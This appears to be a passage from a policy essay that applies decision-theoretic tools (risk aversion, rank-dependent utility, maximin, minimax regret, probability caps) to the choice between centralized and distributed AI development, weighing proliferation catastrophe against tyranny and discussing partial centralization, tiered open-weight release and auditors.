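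Suppose both agents agree that a catastrophe would leave 40% of the world's value and a tyranny 20%. One of them values what is left in proportion to its amount, so the losses are 0.6 and 0.8. The expected losses are:

- Distributed development: 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.076
- Centralization: 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.072

This agent centralizes. The other uses a logarithm, which counts every halving of the world's value as an equal loss. Going from 40% to 20% is then as bad as going from 100% to 50%. The losses are −ln 0.4, or 0.916, and −ln 0.2, or 1.609, which gives:

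- Distributed development: 0.10 × 0.916 + 0.02 × 1.609 = 0.124
- Centralization: 0.04 × 0.916 + 0.06 × 1.609 = 0.133

The second agent rejects centralization, although the two agree on every probability and on how much each disaster would leave.

The logarithm belongs to a family of curves that economists describe with a single number, γ (gamma), the coefficient of risk aversion. If a disaster leaves a share *x* of the world's value, the loss is (1 − *x*^(1−γ)) ÷ (1 − γ), or −ln *x* when γ is 1. Each row of the table has its own scale, so expected losses can be compared only within a row.

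| γ | Severity ratio | Expected loss, distributed | Expected loss, centralized | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1.33 | 0.076 | 0.072 | Centralize |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.0956 | 0.0957 | Almost indifferent |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1.76 | 0.124 | 0.133 | Do not centralize |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.23 | 0.30 | Do not centralize |

Macroeconomists mostly use risk-aversion coefficients of 1 or more, and an agent in that range would reject centralization here. But this result depends on the assumption that tyranny leaves less than catastrophe does. If the two figures were swapped, centralizing would be the better choice in every row, and greater risk aversion would strengthen the case for it.

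One objection is that curved utility isn't really about risk. The logarithmic agent still minimizes expected loss, and only its losses have changed, raising the severity ratio from 1.33 to 1.76. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the objection with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having none. Curved utility describes the first drinker well but the second badly.

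Whether curvature is appropriate for AI policy therefore depends on what "40% of the world's value" means. If it refers to wealth or the number of people living well, an agent can reasonably think that the last fifth matters more than the first. If it already includes everything the agent cares about, the curve has nothing left to represent, and the two agents did not agree about severity.

The economist Matthew Rabin raised a different objection, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone with curved utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. Rabin proved that this person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, which is absurd. The proof requires them to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, so it doesn't apply to someone with logarithmic utility, who refuses it only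 if they own less than $1,100. Rabin's result shows that one should not infer an agent's attitude to civilizational risk from how they treat small bets, but it does not rule out curved utility for large stakes.

A more serious problem with the logarithm is that it makes the loss infinite when a disaster leaves nothing. An agent who thought a catastrophe would cause extinction would therefore centralize to reduce its probability even slightly, however much that raised the risk of tyranny. Economists who study extinction avoid this by giving death a utility of zero and estimating how far above zero to set the value of life from what people will pay to stay alive.

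### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used this method to ask how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. A peer-reviewed version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Jones considers whether to use AI, not who controls it, but the work is a clear published case in which risk aversion changes the answer.

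In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year for as long as society runs it, with a 1% chance each year that it kills everyone. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up". Society should stop running AI when a year of life becomes worth more than ten times annual consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life in the United States is now worth about $250,000, or about six times average consumption. This value rises as people get richer, and the coefficient of risk aversion determines how quickly.

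| γ | Years to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 1, the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people have to become 55 times richer before it reaches the threshold of ten years' consumption. With γ at 2, it rises almost in proportion to consumption, and a 57% increase is enough. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold falls to five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never start, even with γ at 1. At half that yearly risk and the same γ, it would accept a one in three chance of extinction.

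In the second model, the whole risk comes at once, and society either adopts AI permanently or never does. The highest acceptable chance of extinction is 35% with γ at 1.01, 4.9% with γ at 2 and 1.9% with γ at 3. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives the limit as "2% or less" for γ at both 2 and 3, but the working paper's formula gives that result only for 3.

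These limits are low because, when γ is above 1, utility cannot rise past a fixed ceiling, however much people consume. With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would justify only a 7.1% risk. The gains from longer lives do not face the same ceiling, so if AI also halved the yearly death rate, the limits would rise to 29% with γ at 2 and 26.5% with γ at 3. Jones explains that deaths prevented and deaths from extinction are measured in the same units. A very risk-averse planner might therefore accept a large risk for medical progress but almost none for higher income.

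The same utility functions also give a value for the wealth that centralization might forgo. Suppose each disaster is as bad as everyone dying, so that only the chance of avoiding both matters, and that this chance is 88% under distributed development and 90% under centralization. Distributed development would make up for the two-point difference if it left survivors 15% richer with γ at 1, or 17% richer with γ at 3. Risk aversion hardly matters when the difference in safety is this small. If the chances were 80% and 90%, survivors would have to be 2.1 times as rich with γ at 1 and four times as rich with γ at 2, while no amount of wealth would be enough with γ at 3.

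Some of the model's simplifications make AI look better than it should. The simpler model has no growth without AI. A forum post, *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, allowed 2% growth in years without it. In the cases this affected most, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, or to zero. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk. A later analysis, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), found that a planner might give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk that looks almost negligible, particularly if AI brings fast growth and the planner discounts the future little.

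People also differ in their attitudes to risk, and those who decide about AI may not be typical. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that AI entrepreneurs may be willing to take gambles the average person would refuse. The poor may also be readier to gamble than the rich, since extra income means more to them. Under centralization, a few people would decide for everyone based on their own attitudes to risk. Distributed development doesn't give everyone a say either, because each developer can impose its own gambles on the public.

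### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Explaining the second coffee drinker requires a different theory. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* gives the example of choosing between two bird reserves. One is certain to gain 10 new species. The other has a 60% chance of gaining 20 and a 40% chance of gaining none, for an average of 12. Many people choose the certain 10, and may do so even if they value the twentieth species as much as the first.

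The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility can represent this choice. It is a rank-dependent rule, meaning that an outcome's weight depends on where it ranks from worst to best. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds the value of each improvement multiplied by a weight. For an ordinary agent, the weight is the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent can use that probability raised to a power *k* greater than 1. With *k* at 2, the 60% chance has a weight of 0.6², or 0.36. The risky reserve is then worth 0.36 × 20, or 7.2 species, so the agent prefers the certain ten. Any *k* above about 1.36 gives the same choice.

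In the base case, suppose tyranny is the worst outcome. Distributed development has a 98% chance of avoiding tyranny and an 88% chance of avoiding both disasters. For centralization, the chances are 94% and 90%. If *a* is the chance of avoiding tyranny and *n* the chance of avoiding both, then:

weighted loss = *T* × (1 − *a*^*k*) + *C* × (*a*^*k* − *n*^*k*)

Setting the weighted losses of the two policies equal gives the new break-even ratio:

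1 + (0.90^*k* − 0.88^*k*) ÷ (0.98^*k* − 0.94^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is 1.5, as before. To show how cautious each value of *k* makes the agent, the next table includes the most they would pay for a coin flip that wins $100 or nothing, if they value each dollar equally.

| *k* | Value of the coin flip | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | $25 | 1.46 |
| 5 | $3.13 | 1.37 |
| 10 | $0.10 | 1.25 |

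Suppose two agents agree that tyranny is 1.4 times as bad as a catastrophe. The ordinary agent's expected losses are 0.128 for distributed development and 0.124 for centralization, so it chooses centralization. The other agent, with *k* at 5, has weighted losses of 0.511 and 0.516 for the same two options, so it chooses distributed development.

But someone who would pay only about $3 for that coin flip is extraordinarily cautious. Setting *k* to 2, which is already quite cautious, hardly changes the break-even ratio because both disasters are unlikely. For a small probability *p*, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to *k* × *p*, so doubling *k* roughly doubles the weight on every disaster and leaves their relative weights much the same. With *k* at 2, the 2% chance of tyranny has a weight of 4.0% and the 6% chance has a weight of 11.6%.

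The effect is even smaller for less likely disasters. If all four disaster probabilities in the base case were a tenth as large, the agent with *k* at 5 would have a break-even ratio of 1.49. Moderate caution of this kind therefore matters less than modest errors in the probabilities, since a one-point change in the risk of tyranny can move an ordinary agent's ratio from 1.5 to 2.

The most widely discussed objection to rank-dependent rules is that they can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress stalls and neither disaster can happen, and that otherwise the base case applies. Before the agent knows whether progress will stall, all four disaster probabilities are half their base-case values. The break-even ratio with *k* at 5 is then 1.43, so an agent with a severity ratio of 1.4 plans to centralize if progress continues. If progress does continue,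 the probabilities return to their base-case values, the break-even ratio falls to 1.37, and the same agent refuses to centralize. The plan already allowed for this outcome, so an ordinary agent would not change its mind.

A defender can reply that a cautious agent should make the best plan in advance and keep to it, as a legislature could by passing a law that takes effect at some level of AI capability. The reversal also happens only when the severity ratio is between 1.37 and 1.43. Still, it is awkward for a theory of rational choice to need laws to stop people from following it later.

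Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, objects that Buchak's rule is unnecessary, because ordinary expected utility can accommodate every preference that her rule can. One way is to describe the outcomes more finely. An agent who centralizes may think a resulting tyranny worse than one that would have come anyway, because the agent helped to cause it. With a severity ratio of 1.4, making a tyranny under centralization 5% worse is enough to make an ordinary agent choose distributed development. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the worry that if an agent can redescribe outcomes freely, expected utility may permit any choice. Feeling responsible for a tyranny is a natural reason to think it worse, but the agent should be able to give such a reason independently of the choice it is meant to justify.

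Strong caution also has uncomfortable consequences in other decisions. *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* combines the usual longtermist values with a risk-sensitive rule and finds that the rule sometimes recommends causing extinction. Suppose the future has a 95% chance of a value of 1 and a 5% chance of a value of −1, and that extinction has a value of 0. A risk-neutral agent values this future at 0.9. An agent with a *k* of 14 values it slightly below zero and so prefers extinction. To reject centralization at a severity ratio of 1.2, an agent needs a *k* of about 13, which is nearly as extreme.

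*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that a very cautious agent might do better to reduce future dangers directly than to end humanity. It also questions whether present decision-makers can defer to future people's attitudes to risk, because today's policy affects who those people will be and what attitudes they have. If they can't, a government could not justify extreme caution about centralization simply by citing what future people would want.

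### Worst cases and regret

Some decision rules don't use probabilities, which is attractive when nobody can measure them. An agent who follows maximin chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the base case, both policies allow both disasters, so their worst outcomes are the same and maximin gives no reason to prefer one to the other. This would be true even if the chance of tyranny were one in a billion under one policy and 50% under the other.

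An obvious repair is to choose the policy with the lower chance of the worst outcome. An agent who thinks tyranny is worst then chooses distributed development, which has a 2% risk of tyranny instead of 6%. One who thinks catastrophe is worst centralizes, which carries a 4% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%. Rank-dependent choices approach this rule as *k* becomes very large. But the rule makes the choice depend entirely on which disaster is worse, even if the difference is tiny. Someone who thought tyranny 1% worse than catastrophe would accept a rise in the risk of catastrophe from 4% to 90% to cut the risk of tyranny from 2.1% to 2%. If the worst outcome is vastly worse than the other, as a defender of the rule might say, an agent who minimizes expected loss makes the same choice in the base case without the rule.

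A better version of maximin uses a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who considers every set of probabilities reliable enough to take seriously, finds each policy's expected result under the set least favourable to it, and picks the policy whose worst expected result is best. Suppose the chance of tyranny under centralization is between 5% and 8% and the other base-case figures are certain. With a severity ratio of 1.4, the worst expected loss from centralization is 0.04 + 0.08 × 1.4, or 0.152. Distributed development has an expected loss of 0.128, so this agent rejects centralization. But if the chance of catastrophe under distributed development could be as high as 13%, its worst expected loss would be 0.158, and the agent would centralize. A policy fares worse under this rule when its risks are less well understood, and people disagree about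 which policy that applies to.

Another approach is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy with the smaller maximum regret. An agent's regret is how much worse its policy turns out than the other policy would have in the same circumstances. Calculating it requires knowing what would have happened under the other policy, which the base-case table does not specify. The simplest assumption is that centralization prevents some catastrophes, causes some tyrannies and changes nothing else.

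| Circumstances | Probability | Regret from distributed development | Regret from centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny under either policy | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophe under either policy | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophe only under distributed development | 6% | *C* | 0 |
| Tyranny only under centralization | 4% | 0 | *T* |
| Neither disaster under either policy | 84% | 0 | 0 |

The maximum regret is *C* for distributed development and *T* for centralization. The agent therefore rejects centralization whenever the severity ratio exceeds 1. The probabilities in the table do not affect the choice.

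Other assumptions fit the same base-case probabilities but change the answer. If tyranny under centralization occurs only where there would otherwise have been a catastrophe or a tyranny, the maximum regret from centralization is *T* − *C*, and the agent rejects it only when the ratio exceeds 2. If centralization sometimes causes a tyranny and sometimes prevents one, perhaps by stopping one of several competing firms from seizing power, both policies have a maximum regret of *T* when tyranny is worse than catastrophe, and the agent is indifferent.

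This is the main objection to minimax regret here, because evidence about what would have happened under the other policy is even harder to get than the original probabilities. A supporter could reply that political leaders do care about regret, since the public will blame them for disasters they could have prevented. That makes the rule useful for predicting what officials will do, but is a weaker reason for them to follow the rule.

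### Caps on probability

A cap forbids any policy under which the chance of a given outcome exceeds a fixed limit. In the base case, a 5% cap on tyranny excludes centralization, which carries a 6% risk of tyranny, while a 5% cap on catastrophe excludes distributed development, which carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. People who agree about every probability and severity will therefore make opposite choices if one applies the first cap and the other applies the second.

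Recent proposals for slowing AI development include such caps. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines one from the AI Futures Project, whose example limit for each leading company is a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan models loss of human control over AI, which neither disaster in the base case covers, but the arithmetic of the cap is the same. A 1% monthly risk becomes an 11% risk over a year. If five companies each reached the limit independently, the combined risk would be 45%. A cap on each company therefore permits much more total risk under distributed development than under a single project, and a regulator who cares about the total has to divide one limit among all the developers.

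A cap can also produce perverse choices near the limit. Suppose a better-designed form of centralization carried a 5.1% chance of tyranny and no chance of catastrophe. With a severity ratio of 1.4, its expected loss would be 0.071, a little over half that of distributed development. A 5% cap on tyranny would still forbid it, and would allow distributed development no matter how likely a catastrophe became.

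The best defence of caps is that people can commit to them even if they may never agree on a severity ratio. A government can accept a cap without explaining how it compares tyranny with mass death, and others can hold it to that cap. But somebody still has to estimate the probability. Under a 5% cap, an assessor who puts the chance of tyranny under centralization at 5% would approve the policy and one who puts it at 6% would not, though no existing evidence could show which of them is right.

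Several caps together may rule out every policy. In the base case, 5% caps on both disasters exclude both centralization and distributed development. Gan studies a similar conflict between a cap on monthly risk and a deadline on how far development may fall behind its full-speed schedule. In the main scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. Even if a laboratory devoted all its computing power to this research, it would take at least 17.2 months at the expected rate of progress, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as expected, no policy could meet both limits. A regulator in that position has to relax one of the limits, and choosing which one requires the comparison of severities that the caps were supposed to avoid.

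## Partial centralization

The base case allows only two policies, but most of the arrangements people propose lie between them. Licensing limits who may train the strongest models, restricted access limits who may use them, and either can be strict or loose. Let *c* be the degree of centralization, from 0 for fully distributed development to 1 for full centralization. The agents with severity ratios of 1 and 2 choose opposite policies when only the extremes are available, but they may prefer similar values of *c* when intermediate policies are allowed. Whether they do depends on how much each increase in *c* lowers the risk of a proliferation catastrophe and how much it raises the risk of tyranny.

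### Disorder and dictatorship

*The new comparative economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) models a similar choice. It compares the institutions of capitalist countries by how well they control two dangers, disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is harm that private people do to one another, such as theft, murder, broken agreements and monopoly pricing. Dictatorship is harm that the state and its agents do, for example by seizing property or helping favoured firms keep out competitors. A state with more power to suppress disorder can also do more harm itself.

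Djankov and colleagues plot the losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and the losses from disorder on the vertical axis, in the same units. Each institution is a point, and the best available ones form a curve that slopes down to the right, because a society on the curve can reduce one loss only by accepting more of the other. Djankov and colleagues assume that each extra unit of dictatorship removes less disorder than the one before, so the curve is steep on the left, flatter on the right, and bowed towards the origin.

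The best institution is the point where the curve just touches a line that falls at 45 degrees. Every point on such a line has the same total loss, because one more unit of dictatorship exactly offsets one less unit of disorder, and lines closer to the corner have smaller losses. The line that just touches the curve is the closest one that still reaches it, so the point where they touch has the smallest total loss. To the left of that point, a little more state power would reduce disorder by more than it increased dictatorship, and to the right it would reduce disorder by less.

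Djankov and colleagues place four strategies along the curve, in order of increasing state power, and illustrate them with companies that sell shares to the public. Under market discipline, a company tells investors the truth because it will want to raise money again. Under private litigation, investors who think a company cheated them can sue. Regulation adds an agency that decides what companies must disclose, inspects their books and punishes offenders. Under state ownership, the government takes over selling shares. Societies can also mix these strategies. For example, a government can write a precise disclosure rule and leave investors to enforce it in court, where it is easier to prove that a company broke the rule than that it was negligent.

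All four have counterparts in AI. A developer may behave well to protect its reputation, or because it fears lawsuits from victims. A government may license the strongest models or nationalize the companies that make them. Lawsuits are an especially weak deterrent to a proliferation catastrophe, because no company could compensate millions of victims and its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Djankov and colleagues think regulation is needed only where markets and courts cannot control disorder, and AI with catastrophic uses seems to meet that test. The case for state ownership is much less clear. They accept it for prisons, armies and police forces, but point to the poor record of public enterprises elsewhere.

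Countries do not all face the same curve. Djankov and colleagues argue that modern Sweden could choose extreme laissez-faire or experiment with socialism and still get decent results, while property rights in Albania would remain insecure even if it struck a perfect balance. New technology can also move the curve. Before 1900, Americans settled most large commercial disputes through private lawsuits. Then railroads and other big firms grew rich enough to overwhelm opponents in court, sometimes by bribing judges. On this account, industrialization increased disorder and also made extra state power more useful, so the regulatory agencies created between 1887 and 1917 were an efficient response. They also mention a less flattering interpretation, that large firms welcomed some safety rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Critics of AI licensing worry that large AI firms would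 welcome it for the same reason.

Most of the losses in this model are frequent enough to study, and Djankov and colleagues hold that only empirical work can show which design suits a given country or industry. There is no comparable record of proliferation catastrophes or permanent tyrannies, so anyone applying the model to them has to assume the shape of the curve, which determines the answer.

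### The base case with a middle

The 45-degree line requires a common unit of loss, which people with different severity ratios do not have. They can still share a diagram if the horizontal axis shows the probability of tyranny and the vertical axis shows the probability of catastrophe. The curve is then the same for everyone, but the slope of the line depends on each agent's severity ratio. An agent with a ratio of 1 uses a 45-degree line. An agent with a ratio of 2 would accept two more percentage points of catastrophe risk to avoid one point of tyranny risk, so its line is twice as steep. A steeper line touches the curve further to the left, where there is less centralization.

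Two simple formulas turn the base case into such a curve:

- Probability of catastrophe: 0.04 + 0.06 × (1 − *c*)²
- Probability of tyranny: 0.02 + 0.04 × *c*²

At *c* = 0 and *c* = 1 they match the base case. The squares are an assumption, which makes the first steps towards centralization remove a lot of catastrophe risk and add hardly any tyranny risk, while the last steps remove little catastrophe risk and add much more tyranny risk. Going from 0 to 0.1 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.14 percentage points and raises the chance of tyranny by 0.04. Going from 0.9 to 1 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.06 points and raises the chance of tyranny by 0.76. The assumption could be true if the first restrictions exclude the most dangerous users and the last ones remove the only remaining competitors.

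Again set the loss from catastrophe at 1. A small increase in *c* lowers the probability of catastrophe at a rate of 0.12 × (1 − *c*) and raises the probability of tyranny at a rate of 0.08 × *c*. The agent should keep centralizing until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

0.12 × (1 − *c*) = severity ratio × 0.08 × *c*

Solving for *c* gives:

best *c* = 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + severity ratio)

The break-even ratio from the two-policy model is 1.5. The best degree of centralization is 0.60 for the agent with a ratio of 1 and 0.43 for the agent with a ratio of 2.

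| *c* | Catastrophe | Tyranny | Expected loss, ratio 1 | Expected loss, ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 0.120 | 0.140 |
| 0.43 | 6.0% | 2.7% | 0.087 | 0.114 |
| 0.50 | 5.5% | 3.0% | 0.085 | 0.115 |
| 0.60 | 5.0% | 3.4% | 0.084 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 0.100 | 0.160 |

Each agent does better at its own best point than at either extreme, and would even prefer the other's best point to the extreme it chose before. They still disagree about which disaster is worse, but if they compromise on the midpoint, 0.50, neither loses more than 0.001 compared with its own best point.

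Halfway centralization beats both extremes only for agents with severity ratios between 0.5 and 4.5. For an agent with a ratio of 10, like the one who counted only permanent loss, the best *c* is 0.13. That agent would prefer no centralization, with an expected loss of 0.30, to halfway centralization, with an expected loss of 0.355. A middle option helps people with moderate ratios agree, but it helps much less when people's ratios differ by a factor of ten or more.

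A change in technology would move the best *c* in the same direction for both agents. Suppose AI made attacks easier, so that full centralization would remove 12 points of catastrophe risk instead of six, and nothing else changed. The best *c* would rise from 0.60 to 0.75 for the agent with a ratio of 1, and from 0.43 to 0.60 for the agent with a ratio of 2. Better defences would move both agents back towards distributed development.

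### When half-measures fail

The agreement between the agents depends on diminishing returns to centralization, and there are good reasons to doubt them. One is that a single leak may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five companies hold a dangerous model and each has an independent 50% chance of letting it escape to everyone. The chance of at least one leak is 96.9%. Removing one company lowers it by only 3.1 points, but going from two to one lowers it by 25 points. Most of the safety comes from the last reductions, so a government that stops halfway has accepted many of the downsides of centralization for little of the benefit.

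The other reason is that most of the added risk of tyranny could come early, for instance if the first serious step is to create an office with a veto over every developer. Whoever controls that office can then use the veto to complete the centralization.

To represent both problems, let the probability of catastrophe be 0.10 − 0.06 × *c*² and the probability of tyranny be 0.06 − 0.04 × (1 − *c*)². The extremes are the same as before. At *c* = 0.5, the probability of catastrophe has fallen by only 1.5 of the eventual six percentage points, but the probability of tyranny has already risen by three of the eventual four. The expected loss there is 0.135 for the agent with a ratio of 1 and 0.185 for the agent with a ratio of 2, which is worse for both than either extreme. The agents therefore return to their opposite choices. If they had to agree, both would rather toss a coin between the extremes,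 with average losses of 0.11 and 0.15, than accept *c* = 0.5.

Either problem alone undoes the agreement. Combining late safety with the original formula for tyranny, or early tyranny with the original formula for catastrophe, makes the trade-off curve a straight line. Any agent with a ratio below 1.5 then wants full centralization, and any agent with a higher ratio wants none.

Djankov and colleagues recognize that the curve may slope upward in places, so that more state control increases both dangers, and observe that an efficient institution would never lie on such a stretch. They give price controls as an example. Officials who set prices can favour their friends, which is a form of dictatorship, and the controls also lead to queues and bribery. A corrupt AI licensing office could also increase both dangers by approving a reckless developer that paid a bribe and refusing a careful one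 that criticized the government.

In their Forethought paper, Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that checks on a central project would hold. Rules could make a monopoly sell access to its systems, as competition would, but rules are easier to reverse than competition. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no plan nearly robust enough to make a project obey its limits once it had become hugely powerful.

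Suppose that checks hold up to some degree of centralization and collapse beyond it, so that the risk of tyranny jumps to 6%. If everyone knew that the collapse came just above 0.40, both agents would stop there, with losses of 0.088 and 0.114. A known danger point in the right place would thus bring their choices closer together. If it came below 0.20, the agent with a ratio of 1 would centralize fully because stopping short would no longer be worthwhile, while the other would stop at the danger point.

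In practice nobody knows where the checks would give way. If the collapse is equally likely to come anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it has already happened at a given degree of centralization is *c*, and the formula becomes:

probability of tyranny = (1 − *c*) × (0.02 + 0.04 × *c*²) + *c* × 0.06

The best *c* is now 0.67 for the agent with a ratio of 1 and 0.17 for the agent with a ratio of 2. Their losses are 0.099 and 0.137, barely below the 0.100 and 0.140 they would have at their preferred extremes. Uncertainty about the checks has removed nearly all of the gain from partial centralization and most of the agreement between the agents. Research showing which checks a powerful project could not escape would therefore be very valuable to both agents, probably more so than a better estimate of either disaster's overall probability.

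### Whether the middle is stable

A government that chooses a point on the curve may not be able to stay there. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines this problem using the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that freedom needs a state and a society of roughly equal strength. The corridor lies between the despotic Leviathan, a state that overpowers its society, and the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect rights.

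Bullock and colleagues give several reasons why the corridor is narrow. The state and the groups that resist it both keep trying to expand their power. The right balance differs between countries, which makes it hard to copy institutions from abroad. New technology can also suddenly strengthen one side. Industrialization made mass movements easier to organize and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted with social insurance and formal collective bargaining. AGI could let a state watch everyone all the time, or it could spread to private groups until the state could no longer govern them.

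A state could leave the corridor without nationalizing anything if monitoring were cheap. In 2022, the American road safety regulator made Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this constantly and the police usually ignore it, but software makes every instance visible. Bullock and colleagues worry that laws written with lenient enforcement in mind would become oppressive if machines enforced them perfectly, though they add that this might also prompt legislators to repeal bad laws. This matters for AI licensing because a system that checks every user for signs of terrorism can also check for signs of dissent. Centralization might therefore increase even if the number of companies stayed the same.

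Instability does not necessarily make partial centralization a bad choice. Suppose that, on the original curve, a policy of *c* = 0.50 might slide to an extreme at the start of the period. The agent with a ratio of 2 fears a slide into full centralization, but should still prefer the halfway policy to distributed development unless the chance of that slide is above 56%. The agent with a ratio of 1 fears a slide into distributed development, and should prefer the halfway policy to full centralization unless the chance of that slide is above 43%. These margins are generous, but they would shrink quickly if the curve bowed less.

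The two slides also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A legislature can tighten a licensing scheme that is too loose, although it cannot recover weights that have already spread. It may be unable to loosen a scheme that has produced a tyrant. Someone who expects to learn more over time has reason to start with a scheme that can still be corrected in either direction.

### A central project with limited powers

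Moving along the curve always lowers one danger by raising the other, but a better design might lower both and so shift the curve. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either policy matters much more than the number of projects. But they also expect the good versions to become available together, since a government able to run one project well could probably regulate several well.

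Their main proposal splits the work of making a model between a central project and several private companies. The project would do only the safety testing and the pre-training, which is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. It would have to share models close to its best with the companies, which would adapt them for particular uses and compete to sell them. Further rules could stop the project from making money, buying advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

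Partial centralization could reduce the risk of catastrophe because the costly and dangerous stage would happen in one place, with no domestic rival to race against. It could also reduce the risk of tyranny because many companies would have strong AI, and the project would have no commercial income to buy influence with. But the project would still have the best model first, and it would have to run the model to test it. A few insiders could use those runs to plan a seizure of power. If the project gives companies the weights, thieves have more places to steal them from. If companies can only adapt models on the project's own servers, theft is harder, but the project can see what its customers are doing and cut any of them off.

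The limits do not have to be perfect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a project would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe and a chance of tyranny of 2.5% if its limits held or 6% if they failed. If the limits were certain to hold, the expected losses would be 0.075 for the agent with a ratio of 1 and 0.10 for the agent with a ratio of 2, and both would prefer the project to anything on the original curve. The first agent would prefer it until the chance of failure reached 26%, and the second until it reached 20%. Someone who shares Hadshar and Davidson's doubts would put the chance of failure well above those levels.

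In 2026, the limited project was still a proposal, and Anthropic and OpenAI each trained their own models. Outsiders could buy access to models close to the companies' best, such as Fable 5.2, but the companies could withdraw it. A legal duty to share would be a stronger guarantee, although competition gave both companies a reason to keep selling.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a lighter arrangement in which several projects continue but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Amodei's November proposal for capability thresholds is similar. This arrangement would keep rival experts and products in existence, but the central body would need protection from political pressure because it could stop any company's progress.

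### Tiered release of open weights

The release of open-weight models can also be partial. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers based on demonstrated safety, rejecting the choice between open and closed. Developers would continue to publish most models openly. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, as with some collections of medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without getting its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier.

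Tiered access could preserve much of the protection that open models offer against tyranny. Independent researchers could look for hidden loyalties, and people outside the leading companies would still have capable AI of their own. The weak point is the middle tier. If 500 approved researchers download a model and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39%, and a leaked model is open to everyone. A sandbox avoids this problem, so it seems the better choice for any model whose escape could lead to mass destruction, but it leaves the developer in control of what researchers can examine.

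Legal conditions do not solve the problem of leaks. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Technical safeguards are not yet reliable either. Research on making safety training resist tampering and on erasing dangerous knowledge from models is at an early stage, and users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it. Erasing dangerous knowledge would be unusually attractive if it worked, because developers could then publish a model without giving terrorists much help or anyone else more power.

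When *Beyond the Binary* appeared in July 2025, developers had no common standard for deciding which models were safe to publish, so one could withhold a model as too dangerous while another released a similar one. Özcan and colleagues cite Anthropic's Opus 4, which the company flagged as possibly posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, although those tests do not measure the same risk. By the end of 2026, tiers had become normal for closed models at Anthropic and OpenAI. They had barely begun for open weights, where DeepSeek had promised to write criteria for restricting its flagship models. A tiered system that only some developers join resembles the failed half-measure, since a dangerous user needs only one developer outside it.

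### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Outside oversight could also lower both dangers. An auditor examines a company at intervals, while an embedded evaluator works inside it and can follow its projects day to day. Either could look for poor security that would let thieves steal a model, and for signs that someone was training a model to serve a particular person or group. Hadshar and Davidson propose outside oversight of how a leading project trains and uses its AI. Testing a finished model before its release would miss much of this, because a group planning a coup might never release the model it intended to use.

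Someone has to employ the auditors, which creates a problem that Djankov and colleagues describe in courts. Rich litigants can more easily bribe or threaten judges who depend on nobody. State employment gives judges a career to protect but makes their decisions more political. Auditors may likewise overlook the faults of whoever pays them, whether that is an AI company or the government. Several auditors with different employers would be safer, as long as each could publish its findings without permission from the others or the project.

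In 2026 the United States relied mainly on voluntary testing, such as the vetting under the June order, and at the end of November Amodei was still asking for mandatory tests. Even mandatory tests of this kind would guard against dangerous products more than against dangerous owners.

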